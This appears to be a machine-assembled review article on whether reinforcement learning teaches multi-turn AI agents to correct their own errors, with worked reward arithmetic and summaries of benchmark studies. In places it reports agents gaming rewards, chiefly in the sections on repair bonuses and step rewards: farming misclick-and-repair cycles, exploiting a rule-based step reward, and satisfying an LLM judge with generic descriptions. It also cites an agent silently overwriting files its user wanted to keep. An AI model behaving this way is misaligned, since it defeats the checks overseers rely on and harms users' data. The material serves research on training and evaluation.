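# Self-correction in multi-turn language and vision-language agents: whether reinforcement learning produces it and how it is measured

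## What counts as self-correction when an agent acts over several turns

In artificial intelligence, self-correction means that a system repairs its own mistake. The term became common with language models, where it first meant that a model writes an answer, reviews it and writes a better one. Developers have since built language models into agents, which click, type, run commands and call other software to pursue a user's goal. When an agent makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong file or filling in the wrong form, it has to keep working in the situation it has created. Sometimes it repairs the mistake without help.

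Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, is one possible source of self-correction, but researchers are still working out whether it produces self-correction or only something that resembles it. This is partly because the term is used inconsistently. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) noted that the definition varied between publications, and work on agents has added new variants. In the strict sense, an agent corrects itself when it repairs its own earlier error because it detected the error, within the same attempt at a task and without outside help. Most of what researchers can count directly is recovery, a weaker notion that requires only that the error visibly goes away later in the attempt, whether or not the agent detected it.

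### The agent loop

At each turn, an agent receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, the output of a command or a screenshot. The model then writes some reasoning, if its developers have set it up that way, and chooses an action. The environment (the website, operating system or game in which the agent is working) responds, and that response is the next observation. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this alternation of thinking and acting a form that later work still cites. It treats a thought as an action that doesn't change the environment and returns no observation. The thought's only effect is to add text that the model reads on later turns.

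The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. In the notation of Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, slightly unpacked, it looks like this:

$$\tau = (o_0,\; r_1, a_1, o_1,\; r_2, a_2, o_2,\; \dots,\; r_T, a_T, o_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is what the agent sees at the start, $r_t$ is its reasoning text at turn $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $o_t$ is what the environment returns after that action. The agent chooses by means of a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over possible actions that depends on the goal $g$ and on the record so far:

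$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

In the second formula, the agent's past mistakes are part of the input to its next choice. That choice is sampled from a distribution, so the same agent in the same situation may continue with a mistake on one run and recover from it on another.

An agent built on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read a screenshot and reply with mouse clicks and keystrokes, or look through a camera and move a robot's gripper. Working from images introduces new kinds of error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists failures to locate the right thing on the screen and misreadings of the screen's state, along with the more general mistake of pursuing the wrong subgoal.

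### How developers train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example trajectories. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the example's action at each turn more probable given the record up to that turn, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \pi(a_t \mid g, \tau_{\le t-1})$ across all the examples. If the examples contain repairs, the model learns to produce repairs, but it may not learn when to produce them.

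In reinforcement learning there is nothing to copy. The agent attempts the task itself, many times over, and a checking program or a second model scores the attempts; training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. An outcome reward is a single score $R(\tau)$ for the whole attempt, which arrives at the end. A step reward scores individual turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, describe the standard arrangement: the agent may take at most $T$ turns, its interaction budget, and a verifier then scores the finished trajectory. To see what the training changed, they compare the trained agent with its base model, which is the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning began. (A base model in this sense may well have gone through supervised fine-tuning already.)

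A binary outcome reward gives the same score to a successful run without mistakes as to a successful run in which the agent made a mistake and repaired it. It therefore doesn't specifically reward self-correction, a point that *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) makes about models that reason over images. A step reward could single out the turn on which the repair happens, if good turns can be told from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues say that reliable step scores are hard to get in agent tasks.

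### An airport code in the address bar

A short episode from ReInBench, Duan and colleagues' collection of annotated agent runs, helps define the terms. An agent using a web browser has to enter a departure airport on Delta Air Lines' website.

| Turn | What the agent does | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field | Error onset |
| 4 | Types "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the address bar | The error continues |
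| 5 | Registers that something is wrong | Recognition |
| 8 | Reopens the Delta page to resume the query | Corrective action, then recovery |

Duan and colleagues borrow the word "error" from the engineering of dependable computers, where it has a settled meaning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from the service that the system should deliver. An error by this definition is a condition that lasts. The misplaced click at turn 3 puts the agent in an error state until turn 8.

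Duan and colleagues define recognition as the earliest turn that shows the agent identifying the error, either by acknowledging the problem in words or by doing something plainly aimed at fixing it. This definition relies on visible evidence, and a model might register a problem at turn 4 without leaving any. It can also lead to circular reasoning, because when the repair is the only sign of recognition, it can hardly serve as independent proof that recognition caused the repair.

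Bu and colleagues use the term "error horizon" for the number of turns that must pass after a mistake before anyone could identify it. A click in the wrong box may be obvious at once, while a misunderstanding of the task may not show until the agent has taken several steps through the wrong menu. It would be unfair to penalise the agent for not correcting the mistake before then.

A corrective action can fail. An agent might click "back", find that nothing has changed, and try something else. Duan and colleagues assign all such attempts to the same error until it is repaired. For each error, they specify the observable state that would show the repair. Recovery occurs at the first turn whose observation meets this criterion, so an agent's statement that it has fixed the error is not enough. In the Delta run, the corrective action ($a_8$) and the evidence of recovery ($o_8$) fall in the same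 turn.

An agent may recognize an error only partially. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites work that splits self-correction into detection (telling that something is wrong), localization (telling where) and correction (fixing it). If the agent at turn 5 had wrongly concluded that the airline's site had crashed, it might still have reopened the page, which would have removed the error despite the wrong diagnosis.

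### Kinds of repair that look alike

Much of the older literature concerns models that revise an answer without feedback from a person or any other outside source, a setting that *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* named intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, describe the usual procedure as an initial response, feedback on that response and a refined response. They use "self-correction" more broadly, since the feedback may draw on a search engine or a program that runs the model's code. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* uses the term more narrowly, only for correction within a single stretch of generated text.

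The agent on the Delta site differs from all of these because, by turn 5, the browser has responded to its typing. It can find the flaw by reading the screen rather than by thinking harder, so its job is easier in that respect. But as *ReTerm* (2026) notes about command-line agents, a wrong action may change the environment and so affect later steps. An agent that has lost the booking page has to get back to it, whereas someone rewriting a bad answer can ignore the first draft.

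A screenshot does not usually count as outside help. Duan and colleagues count as self-correction whatever the agent achieves through its own later reasoning and actions, including any retry and reflection routines its developers built in, and they class corrective guidance from elsewhere as intervention. This convention groups together repairs that require very different abilities. An agent that reads a terminal's error message has been told that something went wrong, while an agent that types only three letters into an address bar gets no error message and has to notice the mistake itself, yet both repairs would count as unaided.

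Whether a response counts as self-correction also depends on whose error it is. Bu and colleagues use the term policy-induced error only for mistakes that arise from the agent's own actions, not for disturbances in the environment or deliberate attacks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tests how agents handle outside disturbances by altering the instruction, the context or a tool's output. An agent that receives a corrupted tool output has made no mistake. It has to question its source, whereas self-correction would require it to question its own actions, and being good at one may not make it good at the other.

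Planted errors fall somewhere between the two. The experimenter puts a mistake into the trajectory, so that its location is known exactly, and lets the agent continue from there. To make the errors realistic, Bu and colleagues collect failed runs of existing agents, find the action that caused each failure, and replay the run up to that action or a few steps past it. The agent under test then takes over, with access to the history. However, this agent may not be the one that made the mistake, and may never have been inclined to make it. An agent presumably finds it easier to spot a mistake it would not have made itself.

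An agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. At turn 8 the Delta error is over, but the departure field is still empty, and the agent may go on to enter the wrong date or run out of turns. A run can also pass with an error left unrepaired. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tidies a directory as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep, which a check on the final result could miss. Success rate is therefore a poor measure of recovery rate, and a gain in one after training doesn't establish a gain in the other.

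Repairs also differ in direction. Computer engineers distinguish rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state, from rollforward, which moves it to a new state free of detected errors (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*). Duan and colleagues count either as recovery. Bang and colleagues count only a return to an earlier intact state, so an agent that continues from the error and reaches its goal another way has not recovered by their definition. Recovery figures from the two groups therefore measure different things.

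Restoration is also hard to verify. A screen may look exactly as it did before the error even though a configuration file has changed. Bang and colleagues therefore test behaviour as well as comparing screens. They take the actions that originally led from the earlier state to success and replay them from the supposedly restored state. If the task now fails, the agent restored only the appearance. For example, if the agent had filled in a return date before turn 3, the reopened Delta page might look fine but have lost that date.

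Finally, an error can disappear without any sign that the agent noticed it. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between the two pages and learns nothing new. Eventually it uses what it knows, picks the suitable product and moves on. The loop was an error, and it ended without the agent remarking on it or taking any action aimed at it. Duan and colleagues annotate recovery and recognition separately for this reason. Engineers call this fault masking in hardware, where enough redundancy lets a system recover without explicitly detecting an error.

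### Detection, habit or luck

Three agents could produce trajectories that match word for word, each reopening the Delta page at turn 8, for different reasons. The first read the letters in the address bar and went back for the form. The second learned in training to write that something seems to have gone wrong and reload the starting page whenever a few turns pass without progress, and it does this even on runs where everything was fine. The third has a policy that gives a small probability to reopening the page at any moment, and it happened to sample that action at turn 8.

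The habit is a case of scripted recovery, behaviour that looks like self-correction but comes from a learned pattern and doesn't depend on an error being present. In the 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues observe a similar distinction in computer systems. A system invokes rollback and rollforward on demand, after it has detected an error, but it may apply compensation (the use of built-in redundancy to cover for errors) at fixed times whether or not anything is wrong. This isn't considered a flaw in a computer, and a user whose flight search succeeds may not mind it in an agent. But a script helps only with the errors it happens to fit, it uses turns when there is nothing to fix, and a needless reload can destroy good work. Whether an agent detects errors or only repeats a learned pattern therefore affects how it will handle unfamiliar errors.

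An agent's reasoning text is of limited help in identifying self-correction, partly because words of doubt can be habitual. *First Try Matters* (2025), which studied models that answer questions without acting, found that passages that read like reflection mostly confirm an answer the model has already given.

The same objection applies to judging by behaviour alone. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle objects with robot grippers, credits an agent with detecting an error if it afterwards stops, takes another look, rechecks its grasp or begins a materially different adjustment. It scores separately whether the agent corrected a drift before it became a failure and whether it changed its approach after a failure. It does not score episodes without errors on any of these measures. An agent that rechecked its grasp after every movement would therefore appear excellent at detecting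 errors, because its false alarms in error-free episodes would not count. Comparing the same agent's behaviour with and without the error would address this problem.

Another kind of evidence for self-correction is that the repair fits the mistake. *TEC* (2026) studied this in people. After each failed attempt at a problem, participants recorded a diagnosis and a plan for the next try, and the researchers tabulated how often each plan followed each diagnosis, $P(\text{plan} \mid \text{diagnosis})$, over 2,946 such reflections. Blind repetition would produce much the same distribution of plans for every diagnosis. With an agent, experimenters can plant the error themselves, which is more reliable than a self-reported diagnosis because they know what the error is. Text in the address bar should lead the agent to return to the page, and a wrong date should lead it to enter a new one. A script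 that reloads the page in both cases is not responding to the specific error.

Repeating trials from a fixed starting point guards against mistaking luck for self-correction. Zhu and colleagues put the base model and the trained model into identical states and draw sixteen actions from each, so they can compare frequencies rather than rely on a single click that might have been lucky. A difference in frequency suggests that training had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the trained model noticed the error, since training could equally have instilled a better habit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, use pairs of runs for another purpose. Both runs start from the same point in a task, but only one includes a recovery step, such as a fresh look at the environment. The harness, the program that passes observations to the model and executes its actions,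 supplies this step, so the comparison measures how much the step helps, not whether the agent would take it on its own initiative. The comparison still guards against crediting a repair with a success that would have happened anyway. Kamoi and colleagues similarly call for comparing a model's revised answer with strong alternatives, such as the most common of several independently drawn answers.

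All of this evidence comes from observing agents. One can also work out from the reward definition which habits would increase an agent's reward, before running any agent.

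## What outcome rewards and step rewards can teach in principle

The reinforcement learning that developers use on agents is usually some form of policy gradient, which makes each action the agent took a little more or a little less probable, depending on how the attempt went. The direction of the update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid g, \tau_{\le t-1})\Big]$$

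where $J$ is the expected reward and $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better the action at turn $t$ did than some baseline. The logarithm is the one from supervised fine-tuning, but here a negative advantage can also push an action's probability down.

Much therefore depends on how the trainer computes $A_t$. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method for mathematics problems, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and the group supplies the baseline:

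$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of attempt $i$ receives this one number. In mathematics an attempt is a single answer, but an agent's attempt may run to fifty turns. *TAPO* (2026) points out that each action then has the same advantage as its whole trajectory, so the advantage doesn't show what each step contributed.

### Four attempts at one booking

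Suppose an agent attempts the airport task on the Delta site four times, and a checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Run | First click | What happens next | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Departure field | Completes the query | 1 | +1 |
| Repaired | Address bar | Reopens the page, completes the query | 1 | +1 |
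| Stuck | Address bar | Keeps typing there until its turns run out | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong date | Departure field | Enters the wrong date | 0 | −1 |

Reopening the page occurs only in the repaired run and gets +1. Typing on in the address bar gets −1 in the stuck run. The update therefore makes the repair more likely the next time the agent is in that situation, although nobody labelled it as a repair. But the misclick occurs in both runs, collects +1 and −1, and comes out at zero. On balance the update doesn't discourage the error at all. (The correct first click also comes out at zero, because the wrong-date run drags it down.)

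This tally assumes that each turn carries the same weight, which depends on the algorithm. The original GRPO formula first averages over the tokens within each attempt, so a token in a longer attempt counts for less. If the repaired run takes 10 turns and the stuck run takes 30 turns of similar length, the misclick's net credit is about $+1/10 - 1/30$, and the update makes it more likely. DAPO, a later variant described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which brings the net credit back to zero.

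### What changes as repairs become reliable

Four runs are a small sample, and a simple model gives the average case. Let the agent misclick with probability $p$. After a misclick it attempts the repair with probability $r$, and a run with a repair succeeds with probability $s$; without one it always fails. Runs without a misclick succeed with probability $c$. The expected reward is

$$J = (1-p)\,c + p\,r\,s$$

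and differentiating with respect to the log-odds of each choice gives the average push on it:

$$\text{on the misclick: } p(1-p)(rs - c) \qquad\qquad \text{on the repair: } p\,r(1-r)\,s$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies both by the same positive factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The update discourages the misclick only to the extent that a misclick lowers the chance of success. With $p = 0.4$, $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, if the agent attempts a repair 5% of the time, the push on the misclick is −0.21 and the push on the repair is +0.015, so training mainly teaches the agent to avoid the error. Once the agent attempts repairs 90% of the time, the push on the misclick shrinks to −0.04, and it would approach zero if repaired runs did as well as clean ones. An outcome reward could therefore produce an agent that errs often and repairs well, and the reward would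 not then push it to make fewer errors.

The same formulas imply that an agent gets little practice at repairing errors it rarely makes. Lowering $p$ from 0.4 to 0.02 reduces the training signal for the repair by a factor of 20.

These are derivations. They fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that the quality of individual actions fell during training while success rose, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues also note that the standard objective treats solutions of different lengths alike if they finish within the budget. A repair that takes four extra turns therefore does not reduce the reward unless the budget is so tight that those turns can prevent the agent from finishing. In that case $s$ falls, and training again discourages the original error.

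The reward formulas don't include error detection, so a scripted recovery earns the same reward as a repair by an agent that noticed its error. Outcome reward discourages the script only when a needless reload makes the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Consistent with this, *RAGEN* (2025), which trained language-model agents on whole trajectories, found that reasoning hardly emerged unless the reward was fine-grained and sensitive to the reasoning, and that agents could fall back on shallow strategies or hallucinated thoughts.

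### When repairs are too rare

A policy gradient can only reinforce what the agent does in the sampled runs. Suppose the agent misclicks in 40% of runs, tries to repair 1% of those misclicks, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. Then about one run in 300 contains a successful repair, and so do about 2.5% of groups of eight runs. In the other groups, the update may still teach the agent to avoid the misclick, but there is no successful repair to reinforce.

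On hard tasks, every attempt in a group often fails. The rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the task from that group. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first round of training a small model, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. DAPO keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure.

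When every run in a group succeeds, the advantages are also zero. If all eight runs succeed but four began with a misclick and repaired it, the update does not discourage the misclick.

At the other extreme, when only one run in a group of eight succeeds, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and each failure receives −0.38. Every turn of the successful run gets +2.65, so if it succeeded through a lucky repair, the mistake that made the repair necessary gets +2.65 too. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, warn that dividing by the standard deviation produces outsized updates for very easy and very hard tasks. In their experiments, omitting this division raised success on the harder tasks and had no clear benefit on the others.

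### Paying for repairs

If outcome reward reinforces repairs too slowly, a bonus for each repair would reinforce them directly, but it can also teach the agent to make the error. With a bonus of 0.2 per repair, the rewards for the four runs above become 1, 1.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +0.81, +1.17, −0.99 and −0.99. The advantages now sum to +0.18 for the misclick and −0.18 for the correct click, so an update that was neutral without the bonus now reinforces the misclick.

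The problem gets worse if the agent can repeat the cycle. An agent that misclicks and repairs three times before finishing earns 1.6, compared with 1 for a clean run, and five cycles without finishing also earn 1. Crediting the bonus turn by turn doesn't necessarily help. In the step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its step and all later steps. The reward for a repair is therefore also credited to the turns before it, including the misclick.

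Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an early example of this kind of failure, a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, for instance an estimate of the chance of success from there. Then pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

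$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, 1 or slightly less, that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee, apart from rescaling the original reward.

Say the departure page has potential 0.6 and the state after the misclick has 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$, the misclick costs 0.2 and the repair earns 0.2:

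$$(0.4 - 0.6) + (0.6 - 0.4) = 0$$

The agent gains nothing by repeatedly misclicking and repairing the mistake. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward is $0.95 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.22$ for the misclick and $0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = +0.17$ for the repair. Discounting the second reward by one turn gives a total of −0.06, the same as for any two turns that start and end in the state before the misclick. The repair bonus failed because it rewarded the repair without penalizing the misclick.

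Potential-based shaping can help GRPO only if the algorithm credits each turn separately. The shaping rewards telescope over a whole run, so with $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, they always add up to $-\Phi(\text{start})$. All four runs start from the same page, so each total changes by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The potential must also reflect the error. If the estimate of $\Phi$ doesn't account for the text in the address bar, it won't fall at the misclick or rise at the repair.

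Some recent step rewards give up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Fan and colleagues use a general-purpose decision model to estimate the probability that each step made progress, then add the standardized probability to the advantage. They state that this isn't potential-based shaping and can change what the policy converges to. The added term supplies a signal even when every run fails. In one ALFWorld group with eight failures, reaching and opening the fridge and the microwave scored high, and attempts that had no effect scored near zero. Adding this credit to GRPO raised success in familiar rooms from 66% to 90%. When a hand-written rule replaced the decision model, agents exploited it with actions that did nothing for the task.

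In Fan and colleagues' WebShop experiments, the untrained model tended to choose wrong options and buy wrong products, so those steps scored low, while searching and going back scored far above average. Credit computed against the average of all steps would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. They caught this by examining the scores before the first update, and then compared each step only with others of its kind. This matters for repairs because an agent also goes back after opening the wrong product, and a reward that favours going back everywhere would encourage it whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

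### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Another approach keeps the outcome reward and divides the credit more finely. Feng and colleagues' algorithm, GiGPO, starts like GRPO, with a group of attempts at one task and one advantage $A^E$ for each whole attempt. It then searches those attempts for environment states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and collects the actions that the agent took from each. Every such action gets a discounted return, which is the reward that followed it, shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for each turn of delay. Comparing the returns within one state gives a step advantage $A^S$, and the algorithm adds the two:

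$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in their experiments.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an error and its repair. In one WebShop run, the agent opens the second item on a page of search results, which is the wrong one, then goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another run, it clicks to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks start from the same page, so GiGPO can rank the first item above the second, and the second above the next page.

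This correction can be mild. Suppose the purchase in the example comes one turn after the right click, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The right click then has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and the next-page click 0. Their average is 0.60, so the wrong click still gets a positive step advantage of 0.26 before any division by the standard deviation. Its return is lower than the right click's only because the detour takes two extra turns, and without discounting the two returns would be equal. The wrong click's advantage is positive because the next-page click in the other run has a lower return. If the group contained only the right and wrong clicks, the wrong click's advantage would be negative.

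To credit the repair itself, GiGPO needs at least two runs that reach the same error state and act differently there. The repaired and stuck runs on the Delta site meet this condition. Reopening the page then gets a positive step advantage, and continuing to type gets a negative one. When a state occurs only once, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO falls back on GRPO.

Feng and colleagues found that over 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because untrained agents loop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 11 on WebShop. Zhu and colleagues found that GiGPO also improved individual actions in FrozenLake, a small grid game, but did not consistently improve them on a multi-turn programming task, where the same state seldom recurs. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, GiGPO performed much like GRPO when there were few turns.

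Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, don't need states to recur. Their framework for training vision-language agents keeps the second network, known as a critic, which estimates future reward from the record so far. In the usual method, the reward at the end of a long run travels back one token at a time. Their two-level version first works through whole turns, from last to first:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

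Here $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$, and $V_t$ is the critic's estimate at the end of the agent's output on that turn. The difference $\delta_t$ is positive when results are better than the critic's estimate, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later differences carries back to earlier turns. A second pass then runs backwards through the tokens within each turn, starting from $A_t$ at the last token and adding the changes in the critic's estimate from token to token.

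The critic's estimates can separate the misclick from the repair. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 before the misclick and 0.4 before the repair, the only reward is 1 for success, and neither $\gamma$ nor $\lambda$ discounts anything. In the repaired run, the misclick then gets an advantage of roughly $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$ and the repair $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$. The misclick still gets positive credit, though less than the repair. A lower $\lambda$ carries less of the final reward back to earlier actions and relies more on the critic, which must have learned that text in the address bar is a bad sign.

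Wang and colleagues combined two-level estimation with a reward at each turn for correctly describing the current state and predicting the next one, as judged by a language model with access to the true state. This reward trains a skill needed to notice errors, since an agent that misreads the screen can't see that its click missed its target. The combination raised average performance over their tasks. Two-level estimation alone gave uneven gains and could make training unstable where the intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Agents also learned generic descriptions that satisfied the judge without reflecting the particular state. This was especially evident with two-level estimation, which is more effective at increasing whatever the reward measures.

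### When outcome-only training breaks down

The calculations so far assume that training runs smoothly. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied cases where it didn't in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Each attempt at a task received a reward of 1 if both the final state of the system and the sequence of tool calls passed the check, and 0 otherwise. The untrained Qwen2.5 model solved 3.5% of the test tasks. If every training task were that hard, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

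| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, score (%) | Qwen3-1.7B, score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on BFCL only | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on BFCL, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections on the agent's runs | 25.75 | 19.5 |

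With outcome reward alone, both models ended up worse than they began. Hao and colleagues traced the collapse to excessive probability on the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call and the end of a turn. Fragments of these tokens first appeared in ordinary replies and eventually made up almost all of the output. The agent then can't correct its mistakes, because it can no longer issue a valid command. *RAGEN* describes another breakdown in agent training, the "Echo Trap", in which the variation in rewards collapses and the gradients spike.

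Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed Qwen2.5 model kept its underlying ability. On a different benchmark with its own format for tool calls, it scored 24.75, close to the untrained model's 26. On the same benchmark in the format used for training, it scored 0, while the untrained model scored 31.6. These results are good evidence that the problem was the format, but they are little evidence about recovery, because both models scored 0 on the multi-turn tasks in the benchmark's own format.

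The most reliable remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with imitation. Whenever every sampled run of a task failed, the advantages were zero and reinforcement learning gave no signal, so the researchers trained the model on a correct solution instead. Mixing correct solutions into the GRPO group, or giving the model hints while it sampled, didn't prevent the collapse. But alternating lowered performance outside the training format. On the second benchmark's own format, Qwen2.5's score fell from 26 to 8.75 with the alternating method that left out reflections, and to 12 with the one that included them.

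## Experiments in which a model revises its own answer

Before researchers trained agents to recover from mistakes, they studied a simpler case called intrinsic self-correction, in which they prompt a model to review its own answer without giving it new information. These experiments are easy to run and score, and several problems they revealed also affect agents.

### Review without new information

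*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested self-revision in models from 2023. Each model answered, wrote a critique of its answer, and answered again with the critique in its context. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

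The 2023 paper attributed the gains reported in earlier work to the design of the experiments. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. Others had compared methods that generate many answers with a single answer. On GSM8K, copies of a model that debated each other scored 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a third case, the review prompt gave a better explanation of the task than the original prompt. When the original prompt included the same explanation, first answers scored 81.8% and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

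The paper's diagnosis was that the models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. This does more damage the better the model is. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. If $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that review fixes and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,f - A\,h$$

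Review therefore helps only if $f/h$ exceeds $A/(1-A)$. A model that is right half the time must fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. For GPT-4, which is right 95.5% of the time, the first rate must be more than 21 times the second.

Newer models do better, at least where they can check their work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five of them logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote that used the same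 amount of compute, so that objection from 2023 still applies.

Among the 29 open-weight models that Zhang examined, review still lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a text and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The largest gain on GSM8K that Zhang highlights, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, came even though review spoiled 19.1% of the right answers. (A first score of 17.4% is far below what this model usually gets on such problems, so the second attempt may partly have made up for a badly prompted first one.)

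Models seem to struggle with self-correction partly because they don't apply what they know to their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply. Their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of that gap. Tsui found almost no such words of correction in the data that developers commonly use to fine-tune ordinary chat models, but many in data generated by reasoning models. This may be one reason newer models are better at reviewing their answers. However, these planted errors are easy to catch. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves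 and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models directly to correct their own answers. Their method, SCoRe, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 and became the usual point of comparison. They measured accuracy on the first and second attempts, the share of all problems that went from wrong to right, and the share that went from right to wrong. The change in accuracy between attempts equals the first share minus the second.

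The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition math problems. In one version, STaR, the model imitated its own successful corrections. In another, Pair-SFT, it trained on artificial corrections, each made by pairing a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

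| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with both-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with both-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

STaR's training data contained only successful corrections, and the trained model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both the first and the revised answer were right had the opposite effect. After Pair-SFT with these examples, revision no longer changed whether any answer was right.

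Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The first is distribution shift. The training examples contain the mistakes of the model that generated them, but the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second cause, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to give its best first answer and then repeat it with few or no edits.

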